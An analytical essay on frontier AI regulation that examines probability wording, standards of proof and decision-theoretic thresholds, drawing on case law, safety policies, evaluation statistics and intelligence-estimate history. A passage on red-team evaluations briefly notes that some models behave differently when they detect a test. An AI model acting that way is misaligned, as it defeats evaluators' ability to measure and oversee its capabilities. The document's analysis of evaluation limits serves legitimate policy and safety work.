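# How certain must we be? Probability wording and standards of proof in legal triggers for frontier AI obligations

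## What a legal trigger consists of

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence, and AI companies' own safety policies, impose duties on the developers of some AI models. A developer may have to file a report on a model or keep it off the market. A *trigger* is the condition that brings such a duty, or a government power, into force. Triggers for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly concern future harms, such as a terrorist group using a model to make a biological weapon. Whoever writes the trigger must decide how probable the harm has to be, and how sure somebody has to be of that probability, before the duty applies. A more demanding trigger reduces *over-enforcement*, which burdens or blocks models that would have hurt nobody, but increases *under-enforcement*, which leaves some dangerous models free of the duty.

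Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model helps amateurs make a pathogen. It recruits 40 volunteers with a little college biology and gives them a harmless laboratory task that stands in for the real one. Half may use the model, and the other half may use only a search engine. Nine of the 20 volunteers with the model finish the task, compared with five of the 20 without it. If the model gave no help, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in six. That figure is not the probability that the model gives no help. The result is worrying, but it does not settle whether the model helps.

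A rule for models that "could" help amateurs covers this model, because the test leaves that possibility open, but a rule for models that have "been shown to" help does not. Under a rule for models that are "likely to" help, lawyers could argue either way, since some readers take "likely" to mean a probability above half and others a much lower one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by an organisation that tests frontier models, quotes real texts that differ in this way. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Google DeepMind's policy concerns capability levels at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Amazon promises safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold.

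### The parts

The probability word is only one part of a trigger. This invented clause has seven parts, and a drafter can change any of them without changing the others: "If the agency finds, by a preponderance of the evidence, that a model is likely to enable an attack killing more than 50 people, the developer must not release it."

| Part | In the invented clause | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
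| Fact at issue | The model enables an attack | Computing power used in training; a capability; a harm that has already occurred |
| Probability word | "likely" | "could"; "may"; "will" |
| Severity | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in damage; "severe harm" |
| Standard of proof | Preponderance of the evidence | Reasonable suspicion; clear and convincing evidence |
| Burden of proof | On the agency | On the developer |
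| Decision-maker | The agency | The developer; a court |
| Duty | No release | A report; more tests; tighter security |

The fact a trigger depends on largely determines how hard the proof will be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three candidates. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it is a crude guide to danger. The model's capabilities are a better guide but harder to measure. Risk, meaning the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, is what people care about, but it is the hardest to estimate.

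Other industries regulate risk directly. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule under which the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Aviation engineers base such figures on long records of flights and component failures. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk figures to help decide where to set a capability limit, and then to rely mainly on that limit.

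Such a limit is a *capability threshold*, which describes a level of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Microsoft's policy, for example, has four levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model is at the low level if it gives out only what is already public, and at the high level if it gives a "meaningful uplift" to a moderately skilled person trying to make a known weapon. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a bank of exam questions or a trial like the one with 40 volunteers. Someone has to infer from the evaluation score whether the model has the ability the threshold describes, and the standard of proof governs that inference. A capable model can score low because testers asked it badly.

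### The American ladder

US law has an established set of standards of proof, which the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) lists in order. Courts define the standards in words, but researchers have several times asked judges to express them as percentages, and the table below gives the averages from two of those surveys. McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982) reports a survey of federal judges, in which between 164 and 175 judges gave a percentage for each standard in the table. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the answers of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who filled in a questionnaire at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

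| Standard | What the decision-maker needs | Typical use | Average, McCauliff | Average, *Legal Standards By The Numbers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that reasonably warrant the intrusion | Stopping a car; patting down a suspect | 30% | 42% |
| Probable cause | A "fair probability" of crime | Arrest; search warrant | 45% | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More probable than not | Most civil disputes; facts at sentencing | 55% | 54% |
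| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Whether a defendant broke a condition of pretrial release | 75% | 73% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Firmly convinced | Criminal conviction | 90% | 90% |

A hunch falls below the lowest standard of proof and justifies nothing. American courts do not require absolute certainty even for a conviction, so the highest standard stops short of it.

The Supreme Court has refused to put a number on probable cause, according to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that quotes the Court's 2013 decision in *Florida v. Harris*. Survey answers also varied considerably, mostly for the lower standards. In the later survey, the standard deviation was 5 points for preponderance and more than 22 points for reasonable suspicion. Those judges also placed probable cause almost level with preponderance, though the law treats probable cause as easier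 to meet. If an AI statute borrows one of the lower standards, officials are likely to apply it unevenly.

Standards of proof differ because they allocate the risk of error, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital against his will. Two private parties in a dispute over money share that risk about equally, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In a criminal trial, society takes on nearly all of the risk. The Court placed indefinite commitment between the two and required clear and convincing evidence. The same reasoning explains why an officer may frisk a person on less evidence than an arrest would need. For AI, it suggests that a regulator could ask a developer for a report on less evidence than it would need to forbid a release, with the size of the difference depending on how much harm each kind of mistake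 would do.

The standard sets how much proof is enough, and the *burden of proof* determines who loses when there isn't enough. With the opening example's result of nine against five, the developer wins if a regulator must prove that the model helps amateurs, but loses if the developer must prove that it doesn't.

A *presumption* shifts the burden partway through a dispute. Once one side proves a simple fact, the law treats a more difficult fact as established unless the other side rebuts it. The US Supreme Court considered a similar inference in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020). A deputy sheriff looked up a pickup truck's number plate, learned that the state had revoked the owner's driving licence, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Court upheld the stop, noting that owners usually drive their own trucks and that reasonable suspicion requires well under 51 percent accuracy.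 Justice Elena Kagan, concurring, treated the inference as a starting presumption that a defendant could defeat with evidence about the particular car or driver. A deputy who knows that the owner is an elderly man and sees a young woman driving has no grounds for the stop. The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

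### A probability inside the rule

The probability word concerns the model, while the standard of proof concerns the evidence about the model. The two are easy to confuse because people express both as degrees of likelihood.

Suppose a statute allows a court to order extra safeguards if a model carries a "real possibility" of mass harm, and the court reads this as a chance of at least 1 in 20. The regulator has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. After hearing the experts, the judge is 60 percent sure that the tests that raised concern are sound. If they are sound, the chance of mass harm is 1 in 20, and if they are flawed, it is practically zero. The judge can find it more likely than not that the model carries a 1-in-20 chance of mass harm, so the regulator wins, even though the judge's overall estimate of the chance of mass harm is 3 percent (0.6 × 0.05).

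With the same model and tests, the regulator would lose if the statute required clear and convincing evidence, which judges put at around 75 percent. The regulator would also lose if the statute kept the preponderance standard but required that mass harm be more likely than not. Lowering the standard of proof would not help in that case, because no one in the courtroom thinks the chance of harm is close to 50 percent.

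Under the two-stage structure, two models with the same overall estimate can be treated differently, which is awkward. Suppose that, for another model, the judge is 90 percent sure of a 1-in-30 chance. The overall estimate is again 3 percent, but this model doesn't meet the trigger, because 1 in 30 is less than 1 in 20 however good the evidence. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would treat the two models alike.

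English child protection law has worked in this way for decades. Under the Children Act 1989, a court may make a care order if a child "is likely to suffer" significant harm. Lady Hale explained in the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013) that "likely" means a real possibility, one that a court cannot sensibly ignore given the nature and gravity of the harm. The probability need not reach 50 percent. But the local authority must prove the facts behind the prediction on the balance of probabilities, the British name for preponderance.

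The case concerned a mother whose three-week-old baby had died in 2004 with multiple rib fractures. A judge in earlier proceedings declined to decide which parent had caused the injuries. Years later, when the mother was living with a new partner and three children, the local authority sought protection for the children solely because she might have injured the baby. Two lower courts held that the threshold was not met, and the Supreme Court dismissed the authority's appeal. It had been proved that somebody injured the baby, but not that the mother did, and an unproven possibility could not support a prediction about other children. The trial judge acknowledged that this rule caused "consternation" among child protection professionals, and the House of Lords had divided three to two when it first laid down the rule in 1996.

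With the 40 volunteers, a regulator could easily prove that nine people with the model finished and five without it did, but could not easily prove that the model made the difference. Under that approach, a court that treated "the model helped" as a present fact would require proof on the balance of probabilities before making any prediction, while one that treated it as part of the forecast would need only a real possibility. An AI statute that doesn't specify which facts need proof leaves that choice to the judge.

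California combines a lower probability threshold with a higher standard of proof. Its law on sexually violent predators allows the state to confine offenders after their prison terms if they are "likely" to offend again. In *People v. Superior Court (Ghilotti)* (2002), the California Supreme Court interpreted "likely" to mean a serious and well-founded risk, which need not exceed 50 percent. At trial, the state must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt (*Garcetti v. Superior Court*), so the jury must be firmly convinced of a risk that may itself be less than even. In *Addington*, the US Supreme Court had doubted whether a state could ever prove future dangerousness to the criminal standard, given the uncertainty of psychiatric diagnosis. California's law eases that difficulty by requiring proof only that the risk is serious and well-founded.

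### Proof of danger and proof of safety

Some triggers seem to do without probability, and they take two forms. Under *proof-of-danger wording*, the duty applies only once somebody has shown that the model is dangerous. Under *rule-out wording*, the duty applies unless somebody can show that the dangerous capability is absent. If the evidence about a model is ambiguous, the duty applies under rule-out wording but not under proof-of-danger wording.

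A legal trigger doesn't work if "shown" or "ruled out" is taken literally to mean proved with certainty. McCauliff quotes Judge Jack Weinstein's observation that a criminal standard of 100 percent would acquit all the guilty. Likewise, a duty that required certain proof of danger would never apply before a disaster. If a duty instead applied until safety was certain, it would never lapse, because no finite set of tests can establish that a model will never help anyone to do harm. The trigger would then cover every model and no longer distinguish between them. In practice, people who write "shown" or "ruled out" mean to some ordinary degree of confidence, and if the text doesn't give the degree, whoever applies it has to supply one.

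Lady Hale's judgment makes the best short case against rule-out wording. If unproven suspicion were enough, she reasoned, a judge who could not say that there was no real possibility of abuse would have to conclude that there was one, and the accused parent "would have to prove that it did not" happen. The threshold would then no longer protect families from unjustified intervention. This argument is powerful where the accused cannot produce the missing evidence, but weaker when applied to an AI developer, which controls the model and can run a larger trial. If a trial with 400 volunteers found the same success rates, chance would be a very poor explanation of the gap.

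### What the developer knows

A trigger can also depend on what someone knows. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, calls this an "epistemic element" and discusses a version based on what regulators know. A law could define frontier models as those whose capabilities and risks are still poorly understood, much as US chemicals law separates substances on a government list from "new" ones. Models would then drop out of the category as regulators became familiar with them, without anyone having to amend a numerical threshold. Because it is difficult to tell which models are poorly understood, the paper concludes that a legislature would probably have to use a proxy or authorise a regulator to sort models by a set procedure.

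The definitions quoted in the paper contain a different kind of epistemic element, which depends on the developer. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. This second test was meant to catch future models that achieve the same results with less computing. The test is objective, so a developer who honestly expected a weak model would still be covered if a reasonable person would have expected a strong one.

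A rule that covered only developers who *know* that their model is dangerous would give a company a reason not to run the trial with the volunteers. "Should know" wording removes that reason, since ignorance is no defence when a competent developer would have looked. But it also creates uncertainty, because the company must guess what a judge, who will know how things turned out, will later think it should have found.

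The final version of SB 1047 dropped the performance test and added a cost test. Training had to cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". This gave legal weight to the developer's judgment, provided it was reasonable. Two careful companies with similar models could have estimated $95 million and $105 million, and only the second would have been covered. An agency that disagreed with the lower figure would presumably have had to show that the estimate was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that it was wrong. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, relied on intention instead, imposing reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" the most powerful models.

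Words of this sort need to be defined. Federal criminal statutes have no generally applicable definitions of mental-state terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026), so a drafter cannot write "knowingly" and rely on a standard meaning. Congress also cannot assume that an agency will fill the gap, because federal courts have not deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Institute for Law and AI's paper considers a hypothetical federal law that copies the early SB 1047 wording without expressly authorising an agency to set the qualifying amount of computing power each year. Under such a law, a developer could challenge any figure the agency chose, and a judge would decide how capable a model the developer should have expected.

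## How to calculate the right level of certainty

A regulator should need less evidence to demand a report than to forbid a release. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a formula for calculating how much less. It uses the harm from over-enforcement and under-enforcement to set the probability required before the regulator acts.

### The formula

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the dangerous capability is real. Let *B* be the net benefit of imposing the duty if the capability is real, meaning the harm the duty prevents minus its cost. Let *C* be the cost of imposing the duty if the capability is not real.

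Society gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. Imposing the duty is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*. The regulator should therefore act once *p* exceeds a threshold, *p*\*:

*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, which is the preponderance standard. If *C* is nine times *B*, the threshold is 90 percent, the average figure judges gave for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A judge who requires 90 percent certainty to convict acts as if convicting an innocent person were nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

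John Kaplan proposed this rule for trials in a 1968 article, *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. According to *Session 13*, a philosophy of law handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the rule is that a jury should convict when *P* × *D*<sub>g</sub> is greater than (1 − *P*) × *D*<sub>i</sub>. Here *P* is the probability of guilt, *D*<sub>g</sub> is the badness of acquitting a guilty person and *D*<sub>i</sub> is the badness of convicting an innocent one. Kaplan accepted that in any rational system the necessary probability would vary with the crime and even the defendant.

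The same reasoning works for products that may be dangerous. Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, imagined a drug against nausea in pregnancy that is suspected of causing birth defects. Ten million women get relief worth $30 each, or $300 million in all. If the drug is toxic, it will injure 1,000 children at a cost of $1 million each, or $1 billion in all. Withdrawing a toxic drug therefore brings a net benefit of $700 million, and withdrawing a harmless one costs $300 million. The threshold probability of toxicity for withdrawing the drug is 300/(700 + 300), or 30 percent.

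Suppose the court puts the probability of toxicity at 45 percent. The manufacturer would win under an ordinary reading of the preponderance standard, but Page's calculation favours liability, because makers of similar drugs will use the ruling to decide whether to sell them. The standard's usual premise, that a mistake is about equally bad for either side, holds for the $1 million in dispute between one family and the manufacturer, but not for the effects on everybody else.

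When a duty costs the same whether or not the danger is real, the threshold is simply the cost of the duty divided by the harm it would prevent. With Page's numbers, that is $300 million divided by $1 billion, or 30%.

### Three duties

The table applies the formula to three invented duties for the developer of a frontier model.

| Duty | Harm prevented if the capability is real | Cost, *C* | Net benefit, *B* | Threshold, *p*\* |
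|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the regulator | $200 million | $1 million | $199 million | 0.5% |
| Add safeguards | $2 billion | $100 million | $1.9 billion | 5% |
| Do not release | $5 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | 40% |

The harm figures already allow for the chance that nobody misuses a dangerous model. For example, the $5 billion could represent a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion catastrophe.

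If the regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the capability is real, the developer should file a report and add safeguards, but should be free to release the model. No single probability word gives that result, because the duties to report, add safeguards and withhold the model differ too much in how heavily they burden the developer. If all three applied to models that are "likely" to have the capability, and a court read "likely" as more than 50 percent, the developer would have none of these duties. If all three applied to models that "could" have it, and the court read "could" as at least a 1 percent chance, the developer could not release the model.

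Doctors would find it odd to require the same level of certainty, such as 50 percent, for every treatment. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that a patient might sensibly take a cheap and harmless vitamin on a small chance of benefit, but should accept a dangerous cancer treatment only if tests show it is almost certainly needed.

The 40 percent threshold compares a block with doing nothing, so it is too low if the regulator can require safeguards instead. In the table, a block prevents $3 billion more harm than the safeguards do and costs $1.9 billion more. Choosing the block over the safeguards therefore makes sense only if the probability is above 1.9/3, or about 63 percent. A regulator with several powers has an advantage here over a criminal court. As the MIT handout notes, a court cannot find someone partly liable in proportion to the evidence, but a regulator can come close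 to that by choosing a milder duty when the evidence is weaker.

### Ten models at 5 percent

Suppose ten models each have an independent 5 percent chance of being dangerous. A duty that covers only models that are "more likely than not" dangerous applies to none of them. But the chance that all ten are harmless is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance that the duty misses at least one dangerous model.

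Whether that is a serious failure depends on the duty. Among the ten models, the expected number of dangerous ones is 0.5 and the expected number of harmless ones is 9.5. If all ten developers had to file reports, the expected gain would be $99.5 million (0.5 × $199 million) and the expected loss $9.5 million. A "more likely than not" trigger would forgo this net gain of $90 million. If the regulator blocked all ten models, the expected gain would be $1.5 billion and the expected loss $19 billion, so the same trigger gives the right result for blocking. Requiring safeguards for all ten would break even, because the threshold for that duty is 5 percent.

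The 40 percent figure assumes that each model's chance of being dangerous is independent of the others'. If all ten models had learned from the same data and were either all dangerous or all safe, the chance of having at least one dangerous model would be only 5 percent, but if one were dangerous, all ten would be. The expected number of dangerous models would still be 0.5, and the calculation for each duty would not change.

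### What clean tests can prove

To use the formula, a regulator needs a value for *p*, and much of the evidence will come from evaluations. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes successes as a lower bound on capability, since a model that has completed a task can do at least that much. Failures are harder to interpret because the model may lack the capability, succeed only rarely, or have been prompted poorly.

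When a model fails all *n* trials of a test, evaluators can calculate an upper bound on its success rate, *q*. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, since any higher success rate would make *n* failures even less likely. Solving for *q* gives approximately ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

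Sixty runs without a success therefore support the statement "below 5 percent", and about 300 support "below 1 percent". *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on certifying software, calculates that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. One in a billion is also the aviation limit per flight-hour. Nobody could show that an AI model meets such a limit just by running it many times.

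Safety policies often need this kind of negative evidence. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats the question as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a threshold success rate, runs a set number of independent trials, and concludes that the true rate is below the threshold only if so few successes would be improbable at the threshold rate. To support "below 1 percent", a tester needs about 300 trials if there are no successes and about 475 if there is one.

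Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also reduce the number of trials needed by using a sequential test, in which the tester checks the evidence after each trial and stops as soon as it is strong enough. When the capability is truly absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average. Testing for many capabilities at once requires a correction, because the chance of at least one false reassurance adds up. The simplest correction divides the permitted error among the capabilities. A developer that wants 95 percent confidence about ten capabilities together would allow a 0.5 percent error for each, and would need about 530 clean runs per capability to say "below 1 percent". Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their reported negative findings at the thresholds their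 policy claims implied.

To convert a success rate below 5 percent into a probability that the model is dangerous, a regulator needs a starting estimate of that probability and an estimate of how often a dangerous model would succeed. Suppose it starts with a 30 percent chance that the capability is real, and believes that a model with the capability would succeed in 5 percent of attempts. Such a model would fail 60 times in a row only 4.6 percent of the time, while a model without the capability would always fail. By Bayes' rule, 60 failures in a row reduce the probability from 30 percent to about 2 percent. The safeguards duty in the table no longer applies, but the reporting duty still does. But if a dangerous model would succeed in only 1 percent of attempts, the same 60 failures reduce the probability only to about 19 percent, and the developer still has to add safeguards.

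*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same logic to work out how much testing a regulator should require. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the regulator starts from even odds, a clean result (one with no harmful answers) has to reduce the odds of danger by a factor of 100. It then takes 915 clean prompts to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time from one that does so half as often. If the more dangerous model gives harmful answers only 0.01 percent of the time, the same comparison takes 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. Such suites can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

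Those figures assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. But testers write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will often refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, Kaur's correction makes 300 prompts worth about 88 independent ones. Adding more prompts also doesn't correct for any difference between the test prompts and what real users type, or for the tendency of some models to behave differently when they detect a test.

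A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. Suppose a team of expert attackers can get a harmful result from 90 percent of dangerous models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that testers using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to lower the odds as much, if dangerous models gave harmful answers 0.1 percent of the time and acceptable ones half as often. But testers can learn the team's 90 percent success rate only by trying its methods on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often have such models but almost none publish the rate.

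Even a low success rate may be dangerous if someone can try many times. A person who can make 300 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For tasks with several steps, the danger also depends on whether a failure means starting over. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four steps in order and failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, these results support 97.5 percent confidence that it has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that conclusion for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the steps are no easier in real use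 than in the test. A trigger that depends on a success rate should therefore specify the number of attempts.

A model's inability to complete test tasks supports the case for safety most strongly when the model is far below the threshold. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers evidence of inability a good argument for sufficiently weak systems, but has less confidence in it as test results approach the level at which a system would need stronger protections. The choice of probability word also matters most near that level.

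### Effects on behaviour

The formula covers only what a regulator should do about an existing model. Kaplow's main objection is that most legal standards also change what people do beforehand. A fine for something a company did last year cannot prevent that act, but it can deter other companies from doing the same. It can also discourage harmless activity by companies that fear being fined by mistake. For Kaplow, the right amount of evidence depends on the size of these two effects, which may have little to do with whether a particular defendant is probably guilty.

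Kaplow's approach can set the standard far above or below 50 percent. If a rule would discourage much useful work and the harm is small and hard to deter, Kaplow would require very strong evidence. If the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and the rule would discourage little useful work, weak evidence would be enough. A stricter standard may not protect the innocent. When officials investigate after a harm has occurred, a higher standard can weaken deterrence, which leads to more harms, more investigations and more innocent people under suspicion.

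The obvious difficulty with Kaplow's approach is fairness. It could justify fining a company that is probably innocent because the fine would influence others. *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe's well-known attack on using mathematics at trial and in designing legal procedure, concluded that the usefulness of mathematics had been greatly exaggerated. Tribe argued that even if mathematics made trials more accurate, it would conflict too much with other important values. That objection is strongest where the state punishes someone and weaker where a regulator asks for a report or a safety measure without blaming anyone.

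Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct differently. When an agency licenses a driver, approves a drug or permits a merger, its decision directly determines whether the activity goes ahead, so the probability that the activity is harmful matters. In these cases Kaplow's own analysis comes close to the formula, with the harms and benefits of each outcome included. An examiner should be surer of a driver's safety before issuing a licence to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary one. The three duties in the table all concern future conduct, so the objection leaves their thresholds roughly unchanged. Deterrence should carry much more weight when the decision is whether to impose a fine for having failed to report a dangerous model.

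Many rules do both things. A company decides whether to develop a drug partly by guessing whether the agency will approve it, and an AI developer would do the same if a regulator could block a release. Kaplow adds these effects on behaviour to the direct costs and benefits. Suppose that for every harmless model blocked, the rule also discourages harmless projects worth $1 billion. The cost, *C*, rises from $2 billion to $3 billion, and the threshold for a block rises from 40 to 50 percent. Suppose instead that for every dangerous model blocked, the rule leads developers to make other models safer, with a net benefit of $5 billion. Then *B* rises from $3 billion to $8 billion, and the threshold falls from 40 to 20 percent. Nobody has good measurements of either effect for AI, and Kaplow concedes that the relevant quantities are likely to be hard to find in most areas of law.

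### Irreversible harm and unknown probabilities

The formula adds gains and losses as if one could make up for the other, but deaths in an attack are irreversible, while a regulator can lift a mistaken block the next month. American courts draw a similar distinction when a plaintiff seeks a permanent injunction. Under a 2006 Supreme Court decision that Kaplow cites, the plaintiff must show an irreparable injury that money could not adequately compensate.

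A regulator can account for this difference by treating a temporary block as a separate duty. Suppose that a three-month delay costs $200 million and gives enough time for tests to settle whether the capability is real. If it is real, the regulator continues the block and obtains the full net benefit of $3 billion. If not, the developer has lost only $200 million. The threshold for a temporary block is then 0.2/3.2, or about 6 percent, compared with 40 percent for a permanent one. The argument is much weaker if the tests are unlikely to settle the question, because a regulator could then extend the delay indefinitely. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before a useful model helps find a treatment.

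The formula is also hard to apply when the potential harm is very large. If the net benefit of preventing a catastrophe were $100 trillion, a block costing $2 billion would be worthwhile above a probability of about 1 in 50,000. No available test can reliably distinguish probabilities slightly above that threshold from those slightly below it. The result would therefore depend almost entirely on the regulator's initial guess, and in practice the duty might apply to every model that anyone found worrying.

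Even for smaller harms, experts may disagree about the probability. Page proposed averaging the possible values, weighted by how credible each one is. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the right estimate is 2 percent, and a 30 percent chance that it is 20 percent. The average is 7.4 percent, which is above the 5 percent threshold for the safeguards duty. A court that instead asked whether the probability was "more likely than not" above 5 percent would not impose the duty, because the lower estimate is more credible. Page showed that this two-stage test tends to be too lax when the possible harm is large compared with the cost of prevention. The court in the earlier example of a "real possibility" of mass harm used the same two-stage test.

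For some decisions, a rough range is enough. If all the experts put the probability somewhere between 1 and 20 percent, the developer should file a report and the regulator should not impose a permanent block, whichever expert is right. The experts' disagreement affects only whether to require added safeguards. But Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may give a very broad range rather than a clear line. They recommend a margin of safety, which could mean requiring added safeguards at 2 percent rather than 5 percent.

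Page's average already gives weight to the possibility that the danger is greater than it seems, so adding a margin by lowering the threshold counts the same uncertainty twice and burdens more harmless models. A margin makes more sense if the estimates are likely to be too low. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on estimated risk may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. A regulator that relies on the developer for its value of *p* therefore has good grounds for a margin, though it could also get the estimate from someone else.

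## "Serious possibility" in intelligence and refugee law

Laws usually express a probability threshold with a phrase such as "serious possibility" rather than a percentage, so each reader supplies a number. In 1951, American intelligence officials discovered how widely those numbers can vary. Refugee courts later adopted the same phrase and others like it, and have had to decide cases with them.

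### The 1951 estimate

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies assessed whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, whose communist leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow. In the CIA's *NIE-29*, analysts judged that Tito's regime was stable and that Soviet efforts to undermine it from within had failed. They could not tell what Moscow would do next, but they had seen military and propaganda preparations in neighbouring countries and concluded that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

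A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay first published in a classified journal in 1964, Kent recalled answering that the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was jolted because his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

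Kent was most shaken to find that the board members had misunderstood each other, agreeing on a sentence but not on a forecast. Legislators can do the same, and may want to, because a vague phrase can win votes from people who would never agree on a percentage. Whoever applies the law then has to resolve the disagreement.

The phrase also made it hard to report a change in the estimated probability. By that May, when *NIE-29/1* (1951) reviewed the earlier conclusion, the neighbouring countries had become better able to attack with little warning. The review said that developments gave "added emphasis" to the conclusion, and repeated "serious possibility". A reader could not tell whether the analysts now thought an attack more probable, or by how much.

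Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, drew up a chart that matched words to odds. Their first version had eleven levels, but the evidence behind most estimates was too weak for such fine distinctions, so they reduced it to five. They also ruled out adding adjectives to "possible", because "serious" let a writer hint at a probability without committing to one. On its own, "possible" would mean that an event was neither certain nor impossible and that nobody could estimate its odds.

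Kent listed "could" as a synonym for "possible", but noted that analysts also used it to describe a capability. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" might mean only that they had the ability, with no evidence that they were using it. In an AI law, "a model that could help build a weapon" might mean a model known to have that ability or one that might turn out to have it, and the first takes much more evidence to prove.

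Some of Kent's colleagues resisted. One said artificial definitions gave language a "bogus precision". Others pointed out that many readers want only a general impression and would miss the intended odds however carefully the writer chose the words. Kent admitted this was true and deplored it. According to an introduction the CIA later added to Kent's essay, the effort to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail".

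### Two thresholds in American law

A judge deciding whether to deport someone must define the odds more precisely than the analysts did. In *INS v. Stevic* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a Yugoslav who had overstayed a visit to the United States. Stevic had joined an anti-communist organisation and feared imprisonment in Yugoslavia, where the authorities had jailed his father-in-law for belonging to it. US law forbade the government to deport people to a country where their life or freedom "would be threatened". The Court held unanimously that this protection, now called withholding of removal, requires persecution to be more likely than not. It noted that Congress had written "would" rather than "might" or "could".

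Three years later, the US Supreme Court set a lower threshold for asylum in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). The applicant was a Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been tortured and imprisoned for political activity. She had not been politically active herself, but feared that the government would interrogate and torture her if she returned. An immigration judge rejected both her claims under the stricter test. The Supreme Court ruled that the judge was wrong to apply that test to her asylum claim, because asylum requires only a "well-founded fear" of persecution, and people can have a well-founded fear of something that will probably not happen. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had made a similar argument in a brief.

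The Court borrowed an example from a textbook on refugee law. If a government kills every tenth man or sends him to a remote labour camp, anyone who escapes has good reason to fear going back. The Court added that a person with a 10 percent chance of being shot or tortured could not be refused for lacking a well-founded fear. It gave one in ten as an example of a sufficient risk, not as the minimum, though lawyers often treat it as the asylum threshold. The Court left the immigration authorities to work out the details case by case.

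Withholding is mandatory once the applicant proves the risk, but it only prevents deportation to the dangerous country. The government may still send the person to another country that will accept them. Asylum is more valuable and can lead to permanent residence, but the government may refuse it even to someone who qualifies. In one case the Court cited, an Afghan qualified for both and received only withholding.

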